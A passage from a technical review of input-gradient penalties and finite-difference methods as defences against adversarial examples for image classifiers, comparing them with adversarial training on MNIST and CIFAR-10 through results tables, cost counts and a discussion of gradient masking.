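In the two-input example, the curvature along g is 6.25. Half the curvature times h is 0.031, which is the amount by which D exceeds 2.5.

Finlay and Oberman argue that the finite-difference error is useful. A robust network needs a small linearization error as well as a small gradient, and minimising D² reduces both, whereas an exact penalty acts only on the gradient.

The argument is strongest for ReLU networks, where the slope changes only in jumps. Suppose the loss is x + max(0, x − b), with x = 1 and b = 1.005. The ReLU is off at x, so the slope there is 1 and the exact penalty has zero derivative with respect to b. Double backpropagation therefore cannot move the kink. A finite-difference step of 0.01 switches the ReLU on and raises the loss from 1 to 1.015. The finite-difference slope D is then 1.5, and the derivative of D² with respect to b is −300, so gradient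 descent raises b and moves the kink away from the training point. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* shows the corresponding jumps in the exact penalty of a small ReLU network fitted to a sine curve, although averaging over a batch of 256 points made the penalty almost smooth.

The finite difference controls curvature only in one direction, at the training points, and over the distance h. An ℓ∞ attack of size 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, which is 174 times the usual step. If the loss bends downward between x and x + hu, D is smaller than the true slope, so training can lower the penalty without lowering the gradient.

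Finlay and Oberman measured the effect on CIFAR-10 networks with a squared ℓ2 penalty and λ = 1. ω(0.5) is the estimated largest linearization error for input changes of ℓ2 size up to 0.5. The loss in both columns is the highest wrong-class output minus the correct-class output.

| Network | Mean ℓ2 norm of the gradient | ω(0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 3.05 | 1.80 |
| Double backpropagation | 2.75 | 1.31 |
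| Finite differences | 0.35 | 0.02 |

Finite differences produced a far flatter loss, as expected from the argument. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of curvature, because double backpropagation barely reduced the gradient, which it penalises directly. The exact penalty may have been much weaker than expected from its λ, for example if the program took the input gradient of the batch's average loss instead of its summed loss.

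In their experiments with the ℓ1 version and λ = 1, the error on unchanged images rose to 39.68% at h = 0.0001, against 12.62% for double backpropagation, even though smaller steps should bring the two methods' results closer together. The ReLU example suggests why. A shorter step crosses fewer kinks, but each kink it does cross changes the parameter gradient by an amount proportional to 1/h, so the updates become noisier as h shrinks.

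### DataGrad

Ororbia, Kifer and Giles had already used finite differences in DataGrad, their 2016 method, but they took the difference between two parameter gradients instead of two losses. The method in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* moves the input to x̂ = x + r v and divides the change in the parameter gradient by r, as in the numerical check on the two-input classifier. Here r is a small constant and v is the derivative of the chosen norm with respect to g: sign(g) for the ℓ1 norm, or 2g for the squared ℓ2 norm. The whole update direction is

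(1 − λ/r) ∇θL(x) + (λ/r) ∇θL(x̂)

This takes two forward and two backward passes, or 4N − 1 linear operations, the same as double backpropagation, but it needs no second derivatives. It also needs little extra memory, because the program can finish with x before it starts on x̂. Finlay and Oberman's method has to keep the forward values for both points, because each example's weight in the update depends on its slope D.

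With the ℓ1 norm, x̂ is the FGSM example of size r, so the update is a form of adversarial training. Setting λ to r/2 gives the method of Goodfellow and colleagues, and setting it to r means training only on altered images. *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* concludes that these methods optimise the DataGrad objective, but this is accurate only for small steps. At r = 0.25, the size Goodfellow and colleagues used in their MNIST attack, the difference between the two gradients also reflects how the loss curves between the original and altered images.

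Ororbia, Kifer and Giles tested DataGrad on MNIST with networks of three hidden layers, each with 784 ReLU neurons. They searched over λ and r, and used FGSM examples computed on each network itself:

| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM, ε = 0.05 | FGSM, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 97.99% | 49.06% | 10.83% |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 98.41% | 71.69% | 30.05% |
| DataGrad, ℓ1 norm | 98.83% | 94.41% | 83.74% |

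The best DataGrad network used λ = 0.01 and r = 0.1, which gives the clean gradient a weight of 0.9 and the altered one 0.1. At ε = 0.1, it correctly classified 94.27% of FGSM examples transferred from the undefended network. The squared ℓ2 version with the same λ and r reached 17.61%. This comparison is weak evidence about which norm is better, because the squared ℓ2 version takes an unnormalised step, 2rg, that shrinks with the gradient, and its λ multiplies a different quantity.

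They got their best results by also training the network to recognise how far an image had been rotated. With λ = 0.1 and r = 0.1, this network scored 99.03% on clean images and 97.50% on transferred FGSM examples at ε = 0.1. Much of that gain may come from the larger λ. At λ = 0.01, the network with the rotation task scored 93.79% under the transferred attack with r = 0.1, compared with 94.27% without the task, and 92.72% with r = 0.05, compared with 85.78%. All these attacks take a single step, and DataGrad with the ℓ1 norm trains on that kind of example, so the results do not show how well the networks would resist PGD.

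### Measured training times

Finlay and Oberman report that finite differences were roughly 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks sized for MNIST and roughly 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. Here "50% faster" means about half the time, based on their CIFAR-10 timings for a 34-layer residual network on a single GeForce 1080 Ti graphics card.

These hours can be checked by extending the operation count in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, which leaves out the operations that turn backward values into weight gradients. Each of these takes as many multiplications as a forward operation. Ordinary training needs N of them, and training with either penalty needs 2N. The attack steps in adversarial training need none because they change only the image. The totals are 3N − 1 operations for ordinary training, 7N − 2 for finite differences, 6N − 1 for double backpropagation and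 17N − 1 for adversarial training with a 7-step attack.

| Training method | Hours | Measured ratio | Ratio from the count, N = 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.06 | 1 | 1 |
| Finite-difference penalty | 5.08–5.22 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Double backpropagation | 9.60–9.89 | 4.7–4.8 | 2.0 |
| 7-step adversarial training, ε = 2/255 | 10.82 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 7-step adversarial training, ε = 8/255 | 12.10 | 5.9 | 5.7 |

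The operation count fits the times for finite differences and adversarial training well, but not the time for double backpropagation. By the count, finite differences should be about 16% slower than double backpropagation, but they were faster because double backpropagation took more than twice as long as its count would suggest. A likely cause is that libraries have highly tuned code for ordinary passes and slower general-purpose code for differentiating the backward pass, particularly through layers such as batch normalization that the count ignores. On the small network of Ross and Doshi-Velez, double backpropagation ran at about the expected speed, so the slowdown seems to depend on the network and the software. The 10% gain from finite differences on MNIST-sized networks is also smaller than the 12% gap between the two adversarial training runs, which do the same amount of work.

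Finlay and Oberman also timed the "free" adversarial training method of Shafahi and colleagues, which uses each backward pass both to update the weights and to strengthen the attack. It took 1.91 to 2.04 hours, no longer than undefended training and well under half the time of the finite-difference penalty. The penalty therefore has a speed advantage only over multi-step adversarial training.

Finite differences are still used for other kinds of models. *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (2025), which adjusts image generators to match a chosen reward, replaces second-order gradients with finite differences to save memory and time, and detaches the inner evaluations just as Finlay and Oberman detach u. *Enabling Automatic Differentiation with Mollified Graph Neural Operators* (2025) timed finite differences against automatic differentiation on networks that learn to solve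 the Poisson equation, where the loss contains derivatives with respect to position. On irregular grids, however, finite differences often took longer than automatic differentiation at a slightly lower resolution.

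## Results on MNIST and other digit images

The first tests of input-gradient penalties as a defence mostly used small images of digits, which ordinary networks label almost perfectly. In 2019, Finlay and Oberman called the experimental evidence for the defence "mixed". One reason is that the tests differed greatly in strength. Some researchers used random noise, some used single-step attacks, and a few used 40-step attacks.

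### Random noise in 2015

Lyu and colleagues trained networks with their dual-norm penalties without differentiating the input gradient. At each step they moved the training image a distance σ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then trained the network on the moved image alone. To first order, this minimises L + σ‖g‖∗. They mostly used the ℓ2 version with σ = 1 and pixel values between 0 and 1. This is a large step, since they found that moving an image by 0.27 along the gradient was enough, on average, to turn a simple softmax classifier's correct prediction into a wrong one. Their method was therefore closer to adversarial training than to an exact penalty on the input gradient at x.

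The ℓ2 input-gradient penalty improved accuracy on clean images. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, a fully connected network made 94 errors with ordinary training and 78 with the penalty. A convolutional network went from 45 errors to 39, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

To measure robustness, Lyu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the test images:

| Network | No noise | Noise, standard deviation 0.1 | Noise, standard deviation 0.3 |
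|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, ordinary | 0.94% | 1.14% | 2.42% |
| Fully connected, ℓ2 version | 0.78% | 0.83% | 1.29% |
| Convolutional, ordinary | 0.45% | 0.76% | 20.17% |
| Convolutional, ℓ2 version | 0.39% | 0.44% | 14.36% |

*Error rates on the MNIST test set.*

Lyu and colleagues' method helped at every noise level, but noise is a poor substitute for an attacker. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves an MNIST image a distance of about 2.8, ten times the 0.27 that is enough to fool their softmax classifier when the image is moved along the gradient. Yet this noise raised the classifier's error rate only from 6.02% to 11.99%. They chose noise because a recent theoretical study had linked it to adversarial examples. In a separate analysis, they estimated that adversarial examples very rarely arise by chance and concluded that worries about them were "somewhat over cautious",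 but this conclusion does not apply to an attacker who searches for them.

### Transferred and white-box FGSM

Ross and Doshi-Velez ran the first real attacks on networks trained with double backpropagation. They used MNIST, the Street View House Numbers dataset (SVHN), which they converted to greyscale, and notMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. On each dataset, they trained the same network, with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 1,024 neurons, in four ways: normally, with defensive distillation at a temperature of 50, with FGSM adversarial training at ε = 0.3, and with the squared ℓ2 penalty. They then computed FGSM examples on each trained network and tested all four networks on them, so each network faced one white-box attack and three transferred ones.

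They trained penalised networks with a range of λ values and picked the one with the highest accuracy on transferred FGSM examples from a validation set, as long as its clean accuracy was at least 97% of the normal level. This tuned the penalty to the kind of attack it later did best on, while distillation and adversarial training each ran at a single setting. On SVHN, a larger λ made the gradients smaller and raised accuracy under FGSM, but slowed learning. When λ was too large, accuracy was the same on clean and attacked images, as it would be for a network that largely ignores its input.

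The penalised networks resisted transferred FGSM examples well on all three datasets. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better up to ε = 0.3, the perturbation size used in training, and the penalty was generally better at larger ε.

The white-box results were weaker. Ross and Doshi-Velez wrote that the penalised networks "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks". In the thesis *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, Ross reported that the accuracy of these networks fell more slowly than that of undefended networks as ε grew, but faster than that of adversarially trained ones. Ross and Doshi-Velez's closing claim that the penalty increases robustness "as much or more than adversarial training" therefore holds only for the transferred attacks.

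FGSM examples computed on a penalised network fooled the other three networks about as often as they fooled the penalised one. Ross and Doshi-Velez suggested that the penalty might even be useful to attackers for this reason. *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* reports a similar pattern for DataGrad on MNIST. FGSM examples of size 0.1 computed on the ℓ1 DataGrad network left the undefended network with 78.44% accuracy, about five points below the DataGrad network's accuracy on the same examples. But the undefended network's own examples cut its accuracy to about 11%, so an attacker with access to that network would have no reason to compute examples on the penalised one instead.

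Ross and Doshi-Velez also ran a targeted version of FGSM, which steps towards a chosen wrong label instead of away from the correct one:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇x L_target)

Here L_target is the loss computed as if the wrong label were correct. For digits, the target was often the next digit up. This attack worked on the distilled networks, whose ordinary FGSM gradients had been too small to change the image. It worked because the gradient of log p is ∇p/p, which is very large when p is close to zero, as it is for the wrong classes in distilled networks. The penalised networks were as robust to the targeted attack as to the ordinary one.

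Gradient masking occurs when an attacker's gradients are tiny or useless although adversarial examples still exist nearby. In the two-input classifier, the loss gradient could vanish just because the classifier had become extremely confident. The penalised MNIST networks instead gave wrong classes small but clearly nonzero probabilities, and their gradients for the correct and target labels had similar sizes. The thesis argues that the penalty makes gradients smaller but more informative, so an attacker who follows them still succeeds but has to change the image more.

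### Combining the penalty with adversarial training

On SVHN, a network trained with both the penalty and FGSM adversarial training was the most accurate against white-box attacks and against examples transferred from ordinary networks. No network was robust to examples transferred from a network trained with the penalty.

Adversarial training and input-gradient penalties seem to fail on different images. Ross and Doshi-Velez took FGSM examples of size 0.4 on MNIST and recorded which of them fooled each network. Among the examples computed on the adversarially trained network, the ones that fooled it overlapped relatively little with the ones that fooled the penalised network. They suggested that combining networks with different defences might protect against transferred attacks, unless the attacker computes them on a penalised network.

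### Attacks that also fool people

Ross and Doshi-Velez decided that accuracy was the wrong measure for two stronger attacks, the targeted attack repeated over many steps and the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA). JSMA repeatedly changes the pixels that most raise the target class's probability and lower those of the other classes, until the network predicts the target or the distortion reaches a limit. On penalised networks, these attacks often turned one digit into a convincing picture of another, and a network that classifies such a picture as the new digit has arguably made no mistake.

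In a test, 11 people each saw 30 altered images without the original labels. They named the most and second most plausible digits, or marked the image as unrecognisable. Every image had already fooled the network it was made for.

| Images and outcome | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Penalised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, JSMA: person fooled | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| MNIST, JSMA: mistake reasonable | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
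| SVHN, repeated targeted attack: person fooled | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| SVHN, repeated targeted attack: mistake reasonable | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

"Person fooled" means that the participant's first choice was the attacker's target. "Mistake reasonable" also counts cases where the target was the second choice or the participant found the image unrecognisable.

The study was a small pilot in which 11 people each judged 30 images, giving 330 answers, or about 55 for each network and dataset. The MNIST percentages are consistent with 9 people-fooling images out of 55 for the penalised network and 1 out of 50 for the ordinary one. The differences in how often participants found a mistake unreasonable had p-values of 0.07 on MNIST and 0.08 on SVHN, both above the usual 0.05 threshold. On SVHN, the ordinary network's images fooled people almost as often as the penalised network's. The study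 also left out adversarial training, and its penalised networks were not the ones in the FGSM tests, because they used the certainty-sensitivity penalty and a shorter training schedule.

Even for the penalised MNIST network, about five in six successful attacks did not fool the participants, so those images are still adversarial examples in the ordinary sense. An ℓ∞ limit would also have kept accuracy meaningful, since people can still read MNIST digits after a change of 0.25 per pixel. Ross and Doshi-Velez reported no accuracy under an iterative attack with such a limit.

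The resemblance to the target may partly reflect the size of the change. Lyu and colleagues had already found that magnifying perturbations from a sigmoid network on MNIST tenfold made a 2 look like a 7, a 3 like an 8 and a 6 like a 5. A network that misclassifies images only after larger changes will therefore tend to produce adversarial images that look more like the target digit.

*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) trained 16 MNIST networks with double backpropagation, with λ from 10 to 180,000, and found that the more robust networks had input gradients more closely aligned with the image. These values of λ look very large compared with those of Varga and colleagues, whose MNIST networks collapsed above about 20. The difference could come from averaging the loss over each batch before taking the input gradient. With batches of 100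 images, a λ of 180,000 would then act like 18.

### A penalty on every output

Seck and colleagues penalised the ℓ1 norm of each class output's gradient, as described earlier, and tested the penalty on MNIST with white-box FGSM at ε = 0.3. Network A had three convolutional layers before its output layer, B had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and C had three fully connected layers. They trained each network ten times for every λ:

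| λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.6% (5.0) | 3.2% (0.8) | 13.7% (6.6) |
| 1 | 28.8% (9.3) | 3.0% (1.1) | 20.0% (5.6) |
| 10 | 46.0% (10.2) | 3.7% (0.7) | 18.2% (10.0) |
| 25 | 45.0% (4.4) | 4.7% (1.9) | 25.8% (12.0) |
| 50 | 45.1% (5.4) | 6.4% (3.3) | 29.9% (14.2) |

*Accuracy under FGSM, with the standard deviation over ten runs in brackets.*

Raising λ from 0.1 to 50 roughly doubled accuracy under attack in all three networks, while clean accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.4%. No run used λ = 0, so the table compares stronger penalties with weaker ones, not with ordinary training. Network B's accuracy under attack never reached the 10% that random guessing would give, and network C's results varied widely between runs. Seck and colleagues concluded that the gain was "clearly not enough to call it a robust model".

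The results also suggest why the penalty failed. A network that gives every class a probability of 0.1 has a loss of log 10 ≈ 2.30 and no penalty. If training with λ = 50 did better than that, the summed ℓ1 norms averaged less than 2.30/50 = 0.046 on the training images. To first order, an attack of size 0.3 could then change an output by at most 0.3 × 0.046 ≈ 0.014, far too little to alter a confident prediction. Yet FGSM fooled A on more than half of the test images and B on nearly all of them. Unless the gradients were much larger on test images than on training images, the outputs must have changed sharply somewhere between the original and attacked images. This is the previous decade's objection about nearby points. The argument assumes that the program computed the penalty as the formula states.

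Ross's thesis describes a similar problem in a small network with two inputs. When the penalty was much larger than the ordinary loss, training moved toward solutions with zero gradient in some regions, usually at the edges of the data. A penalty on second derivatives gave a wider and flatter decision boundary.

Seck and colleagues then added the penalty to FGSM adversarial training. At ε = 0.3, adversarial training alone gave 95.7% accuracy under attack for A, 98.7% for B and 95.5% for C. Adding the penalty with λ = 10 raised A to 97.6% and C to 96.6% but lowered B to 97.8%. For C, accuracy peaked at 97.3% with λ = 50 and fell to 94.7% with λ = 1,000.

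These combined runs penalized the norm of the summed class gradients. That sum is always zero for probabilities, and a network can make it zero for logits without changing any prediction, so the penalty may have had little to do with the gains. This is an inference from the formula, since Seck and colleagues do not specify whether they differentiated probabilities or logits.

Longer training may also explain C's gains at high λ. Seck and colleagues increased the number of epochs from 100 to as many as 150 for the sweep over λ, but the sweep's results for λ = 0 and λ = 10 are identical to those from the earlier 100-epoch runs, so the networks with larger λ may have trained for longer. They suspected that some of the 100-epoch networks had not finished learning.

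### Why one large step is weak evidence

FGSM computes the gradient at the original image and takes a single step of size ε. If the gradient changes along the way, the step can land on an image the model still classifies correctly and miss adversarial examples much closer to the original.

Take a classifier with one input and the score

z = 10·|x − 0.5| − 1

which two ReLU neurons can compute. It predicts label 1 when z is positive. At x = 0.62, with true label 1, the score is 0.2 and the prediction is correct. The gradient tells the attacker to lower x. With ε = 0.3, FGSM lands on 0.32, where the score is 0.8, so the classifier is now more confident in the correct label. With ε = 0.1 it lands on 0.52, where the score is −0.8 and the prediction is wrong. PGD with a limit of 0.3 and small steps moves down towards 0.5 and also succeeds. A test that used only FGSM at 0.3 would count this input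 as robust, although lowering it by anything between 0.02 and 0.22 fools the classifier.

True robust accuracy never rises with ε, because a larger limit allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, but accuracy under FGSM can rise. In the adversarial training runs of Seck and colleagues, network B scored 98.2% when trained and attacked at ε = 0.1, and 98.7% at ε = 0.3. The difference is within the spread between runs, but tripling ε should have made the task harder. The network may have learned to resist the FGSM step rather than every perturbation within the limit.

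### Tests with repeated steps

PGD tests of penalised MNIST networks are more reliable. Roth and colleagues ran 10-step white-box PGD attacks on networks with nine hidden layers. They concluded that their weighted penalty can be an "effective first line of defense" against attacks that corrupt an image's low-level detail. *On the regularized risk of distributionally robust learning over deep neural networks* (2021) found that a first-order gradient penalty made a small convolutional network significantly more robust to a 20-step PGD attack.

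*Generalization Error Analysis of Neural networks with Gradient Based Regularization* (2021) compared gradient penalties with adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give an image and its adversarial version similar logits. With 10,000 MNIST training images, logit pairing was the most robust to white-box PGD, while the gradient penalties were the most robust to black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot see inside the network. Ross and Doshi-Velez had found much the same pattern with FGSM.

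*Training Deep Neural Networks for Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, by Noack, Ahern and colleagues, gives the most detailed figures, using 40-step PGD at four perturbation sizes. They penalised the size of the derivatives of all the logits, not the loss gradient. This penalty is closely related to the random-logit penalty of Varga and colleagues. Their own method shrinks only the correct class's logit gradient and also trains it to point in the same direction as a saliency map, a picture of the pixels that matter most, from an adversarially trained network. As a control, they randomly scrambled the pixels of each map.

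| Training | Clean | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.50% | 78.91% | 9.32% | 3.57% | 1.71% |
| Penalty on all logit gradients | 98.12% | 91.15% | 60.58% | 29.41% | 6.54% |
| Correct-class gradient, scrambled map | 97.28% | 88.11% | 54.36% | 26.26% | 7.58% |
| Correct-class gradient, smoothed map | 98.18% | 92.35% | 66.92% | 41.22% | 11.52% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 size 2.5 | 98.29% | 94.23% | 76.39% | 49.98% | 10.94% |

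The penalty on all logit gradients helped most at ε = 0.2, where it raised accuracy from 9% to 61%. It lowered clean accuracy by about 1.4 points. At ε = 0.3, the size that Seck and colleagues used, the network with this penalty classified only 6.5% of the images correctly. The adversarially trained network also did badly there, but it had trained on ℓ2 attacks, and Noack and colleagues note that training on these gives a weaker defence on MNIST than training on ℓ∞ attacks.

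Smaller gradients did not always make a network more robust. Penalizing all logit gradients produced smaller gradients than the saliency-map method, but the resulting networks were less accurate under every attack. Scrambling more of a saliency map's pixels also made the gradients smaller and the network easier to fool. Noack and colleagues conclude that the direction of the gradient matters as well as its size, because a network does better when its limited sensitivity is concentrated on the parts of the image that identify the digit.

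## Results on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a harder test than MNIST. Most researchers attack it with ℓ∞ perturbations of size 8/255, which makes results from different groups easier to compare. But an early comparison of input-gradient penalties with adversarial training used a much weaker attack, and the two methods performed equally well.

### Agreement under very small attacks

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many copies of a small network with six convolutional layers and a final linear layer. They compared six training methods: ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties on the loss gradient, training on single-step ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks, training on 7-step PGD attacks, and the cross-Lipschitz penalty. For each method they varied ε, which is the attack size in adversarial training and twice the weight of a gradient penalty. They then attacked every network with PGD at 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255.

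The CIFAR-10 results are for vulnerability, the share of images whose predicted class changes under attack. This share includes changes from one wrong class to another, so it does not convert directly into robust accuracy.

Training with the ℓ1 penalty gave almost the same gradient norms, vulnerability and accuracy as training on FGSM images of the matching ε. The ℓ2 penalty matched training on ℓ2 attacks equally well. Both results follow from the first-order argument. PGD training also gave the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability, which does not obviously follow from that argument because PGD follows the curve of the loss over several steps. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concluded that adversarial vulnerability is largely a first-order effect.

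In the trade-off curves for enlarged CIFAR-10 images, accuracy barely changed at first as PGD training grew stronger and vulnerability fell. Past a certain strength, accuracy dropped quickly, while many of the remaining adversarial changes were still invisible to people.

On ten networks trained with the ℓ1 penalty, they also tried other attacks, including FGSM, ℓ2 attacks and DeepFool, which steps repeatedly towards the nearest estimated decision boundary. The networks' vulnerability differed from attack to attack, but it always rose almost in proportion to the gradient norm.

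An attack of 1.3/255 is about a sixth of the usual size. The linear estimate is most accurate for small changes, so a penalty on the gradient at the original image is most likely to match adversarial training against attacks this small.

### Gradients on training and test images

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also trained a second set of networks, with eight convolutional layers, on the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, using PGD training at various strengths, including none. The gap mentioned earlier, between shrinking gradients on training images and growing ones on test images, appeared in these networks after about 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The test loss also rose, from about epoch 40, even though the networks continued to misclassify fewer test images.

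The formula for the loss gradient may explain this. The gradient is the prediction error times the slope of the scores, and late in training the main change is that this slope grows. On a training image that the network already classifies correctly, the error shrinks faster than the slope grows, so the gradient shrinks. On a misclassified test image, the error stays near its maximum, so the gradient grows with the slope.

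The two-input classifier behaves this way when its weights grow from (3, −4) to (75, −100). At the input (0.4, 0.2), which it classifies correctly, the gradient's ℓ2 norm falls from 2.01 to 0.0057. At (0.4, 0.4), with true label 1, the score is negative, so the prediction is wrong, and the norm rises from 2.99 to 125. If one test input in ten is like the second and the rest are like the first, the average norm on the test set rises from 2.1 to 12.5, while the error rate does not change.

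Simon-Gabriel and colleagues studied early stopping by comparing the 20 epochs with the lowest test loss to the last 20 epochs of training. Training longer could raise test accuracy a little, but it made the networks considerably more vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

None of these networks was trained with an input-gradient penalty, but a penalty could leave the same gap because it too acts only on training images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues link the gap to a finding by Schmidt and colleagues that PGD training generalizes poorly to new images and needs more data. RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 entry was trained with 300 million synthetic images, which fits that explanation.

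Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that the gradient at a test image was on average half as large as the gradients around it. To first order, then, even a very small attack does about twice the damage that the gradient at the image predicts.

### Finite differences against adversarial training

Finlay and Oberman tested penalties at the customary attack size. They trained a 34-layer network, ResNeXt-34, with the squared ℓ1 penalty and compared it with networks adversarially trained on 7-step attacks. They drew 1,000 images at random, ran four different attacks on each, and kept the smallest change that fooled the network. The journal version added results for exact double backpropagation and for the "free" adversarial training of Shafahi and colleagues. Converted from error rates to accuracies, the results are:

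| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 2/255 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% |
| Exact penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.5% | 58.4% | 2.7% |
| Exact penalty, λ = 1 | 87.4% | 66.1% | 19.6% |
| Finite differences, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% |
| Finite differences, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% |
| Adversarial training, 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% |
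| "Free" training, 2 repeats | 93.2% | 77.4% | 36.1% |
| "Free" training, 8 repeats | 80.1% | 65.9% | 38.5% |

The finite-difference penalty with λ = 1 raised accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 1.1% to 41.3% and lowered clean accuracy by 4.7 points. Adversarial training at 8/255 reached 54.0% under the same attack but lowered clean accuracy by 12 points. Under the weaker 2/255 attack, the penalised network was 4.4 points more accurate than the adversarially trained one.

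The network trained on 2/255 attacks was more accurate than the penalised network, by 2.8 points on clean images, 1.7 points under 2/255 attacks and 4.8 points under 8/255 attacks. The 1.7-point lead could be chance, since sampling 1,000 images can move an accuracy near 80% by about 2.5 points either way. In this comparison, the penalty's only advantage over well-chosen adversarial training is that training takes a little under half as long.

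Finlay and Oberman write that adversarial training is "slightly better", by about 5%, at both attack sizes. But if each attack is matched with the network trained for it, the gap is 1.7 points at 2/255 and 12.7 points at 8/255. The journal version repeats their sentence unchanged.

At 8/255, the penalty beat the better of the two networks trained with free adversarial training by 2.8 points. Its clean accuracy was also 11 points higher, but it took about two and a half times as long to train.

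### The choice of step size

The finite-difference step is given as h = 0.01 in the 2019 version and as h = 0.1 in the journal version, for the network that reached 41.3%. The journal version also compares step sizes at λ = 1. For the ℓ1 penalty, the step moves every pixel by h/√3,072, which the second column converts to brightness levels out of 255.

| Step h | Change per pixel | Clean | ℓ∞, 2/255 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
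|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 60.3% | 49.1% | 15.8% |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 74.2% | 61.2% | 21.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 85.5% | 73.5% | 30.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 94.5% | 54.1% | 16.1% |

Clean and robust accuracy both rise as h increases from 0.0001 to 0.1, although they usually trade off against each other. The joint increase fits the earlier explanation that very short steps make the updates of a ReLU network noisy.

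At h = 1, the step is more than half the size of the 8/255 attack, and robust accuracy collapses while clean accuracy returns almost to normal. The penalty compares only the two ends of the step, so a long step may have the same flaw as FGSM training, where a network becomes robust to the one step it is trained on but stays vulnerable to perturbations in between.

At the step size originally stated, the penalised network would have trailed adversarial training at 8/255 by 24 points instead of 13. Finlay and Oberman don't mention separate validation images. If they chose h using results on the test images, the 41.3% is somewhat too high.

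### Distances under ℓ2 attacks

For ℓ2 attacks, Finlay and Oberman report the average size of the smallest change that fooled each network. They used the squared ℓ2 penalty here, again at two strengths.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Mean ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.6% | 0.12 |
| Exact penalty, λ = 1 | 95.7% | 0.15 |
| Finite differences, λ = 0.1 | 92.0% | 0.63 |
| Finite differences, λ = 1 | 79.7% | 0.81 |
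| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 93.8% | 0.66 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 83.7% | 0.74 |

The strongly penalised network has the largest distance, 0.81 against 0.74 for the better adversarially trained network. Spread evenly over an image, this distance changes each value by about 3.7 brightness levels. But the penalty lowered the network's clean accuracy by 16 points, leaving it 4 points below the adversarially trained network. At λ = 0.1, the penalty did slightly worse than adversarial training at 2/255 on both measures.

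The comparison also favours the penalty, because both adversarially trained networks learned to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Finlay and Oberman trained none on ℓ2 attacks.

The exact ℓ2 penalty had almost no effect on the results, including clean accuracy. This supports the earlier suspicion that the penalty was much weaker in practice than we would expect from its λ, so we can't infer much from it about what double backpropagation can do.

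### The charge of gradient masking

A defence that shrinks gradients may make attacks fail without making the model more robust. The rescaled two-input classifier had a nearly zero gradient right beside its decision boundary, where an attack that relies on the gradient's size can fail even though a small change to the input would cross the boundary. ReLU networks pose a further risk because their loss can rise steeply just outside a region where the gradient is small.

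The suspicion had a solid basis by 2019. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke a series of defences that relied on masked gradients. According to Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the attacks recovered usable gradients from differentiable approximations of the defended networks. Finlay and Oberman acknowledge that other researchers had since become sceptical of any method based on small gradients.

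They answered with their choice of attacks. Besides PGD, they used three attacks that earlier work had found effective against masked gradients:

- The Carlini–Wagner attack uses a loss that measures how close the input is to the decision boundary, and so does not fade when the network is confident.
- The Boundary attack needs no gradients. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves towards the original, using only the predicted classes.
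- LogBarrier also starts from a misclassified image and closes in on the original while keeping the prediction wrong.

Starting far from the original image helps because the attack cannot get stuck at its starting point in a flat region around that image. PGD found the closest adversarial example for most images, and one of the other three attacks did so for a "significant portion".

This is a reasonable reply, because the 41.3% already includes every success of the gradient-free attack. It would be more convincing if Finlay and Oberman had reported how often each attack won on each network. If the other three attacks had won much more often on the penalised networks than on the adversarially trained ones, that would point to some masking.

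They measured the margin between the best wrong class and the correct one, and found a far flatter surface with the finite-difference penalty. They also made these measurements for adversarial training. The network adversarially trained at 8/255 had a mean gradient norm of 0.40, against 0.35 for the one with the strong ℓ2 penalty, and the same estimated linearization error. PGD training therefore affects the loss surface in a very similar way to the penalty.

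The last evidence of robustness comes from randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to an image thousands of times and returns the class the network predicts most often. A theorem then gives an ℓ2 distance within which no change to the image can alter that class. At a distance of 0.5, the journal version reports a certified accuracy of 37% for the network with the strong ℓ2 penalty and 8% for the undefended one. Cohen and colleagues reached 43% by training on noisy images, and Salman and colleagues reached 57% by adding adversarial training.

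Bishop's equivalence between noise and the squared ℓ2 penalty would predict the closeness to Cohen's result. However, the certificate answers the masking charge only indirectly, because it applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to the network without added noise. The penalised network's certified accuracy also stays at exactly 10% from a distance of 1 onwards, the same score as a classifier that gives every image the same label.

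### Results under AutoAttack

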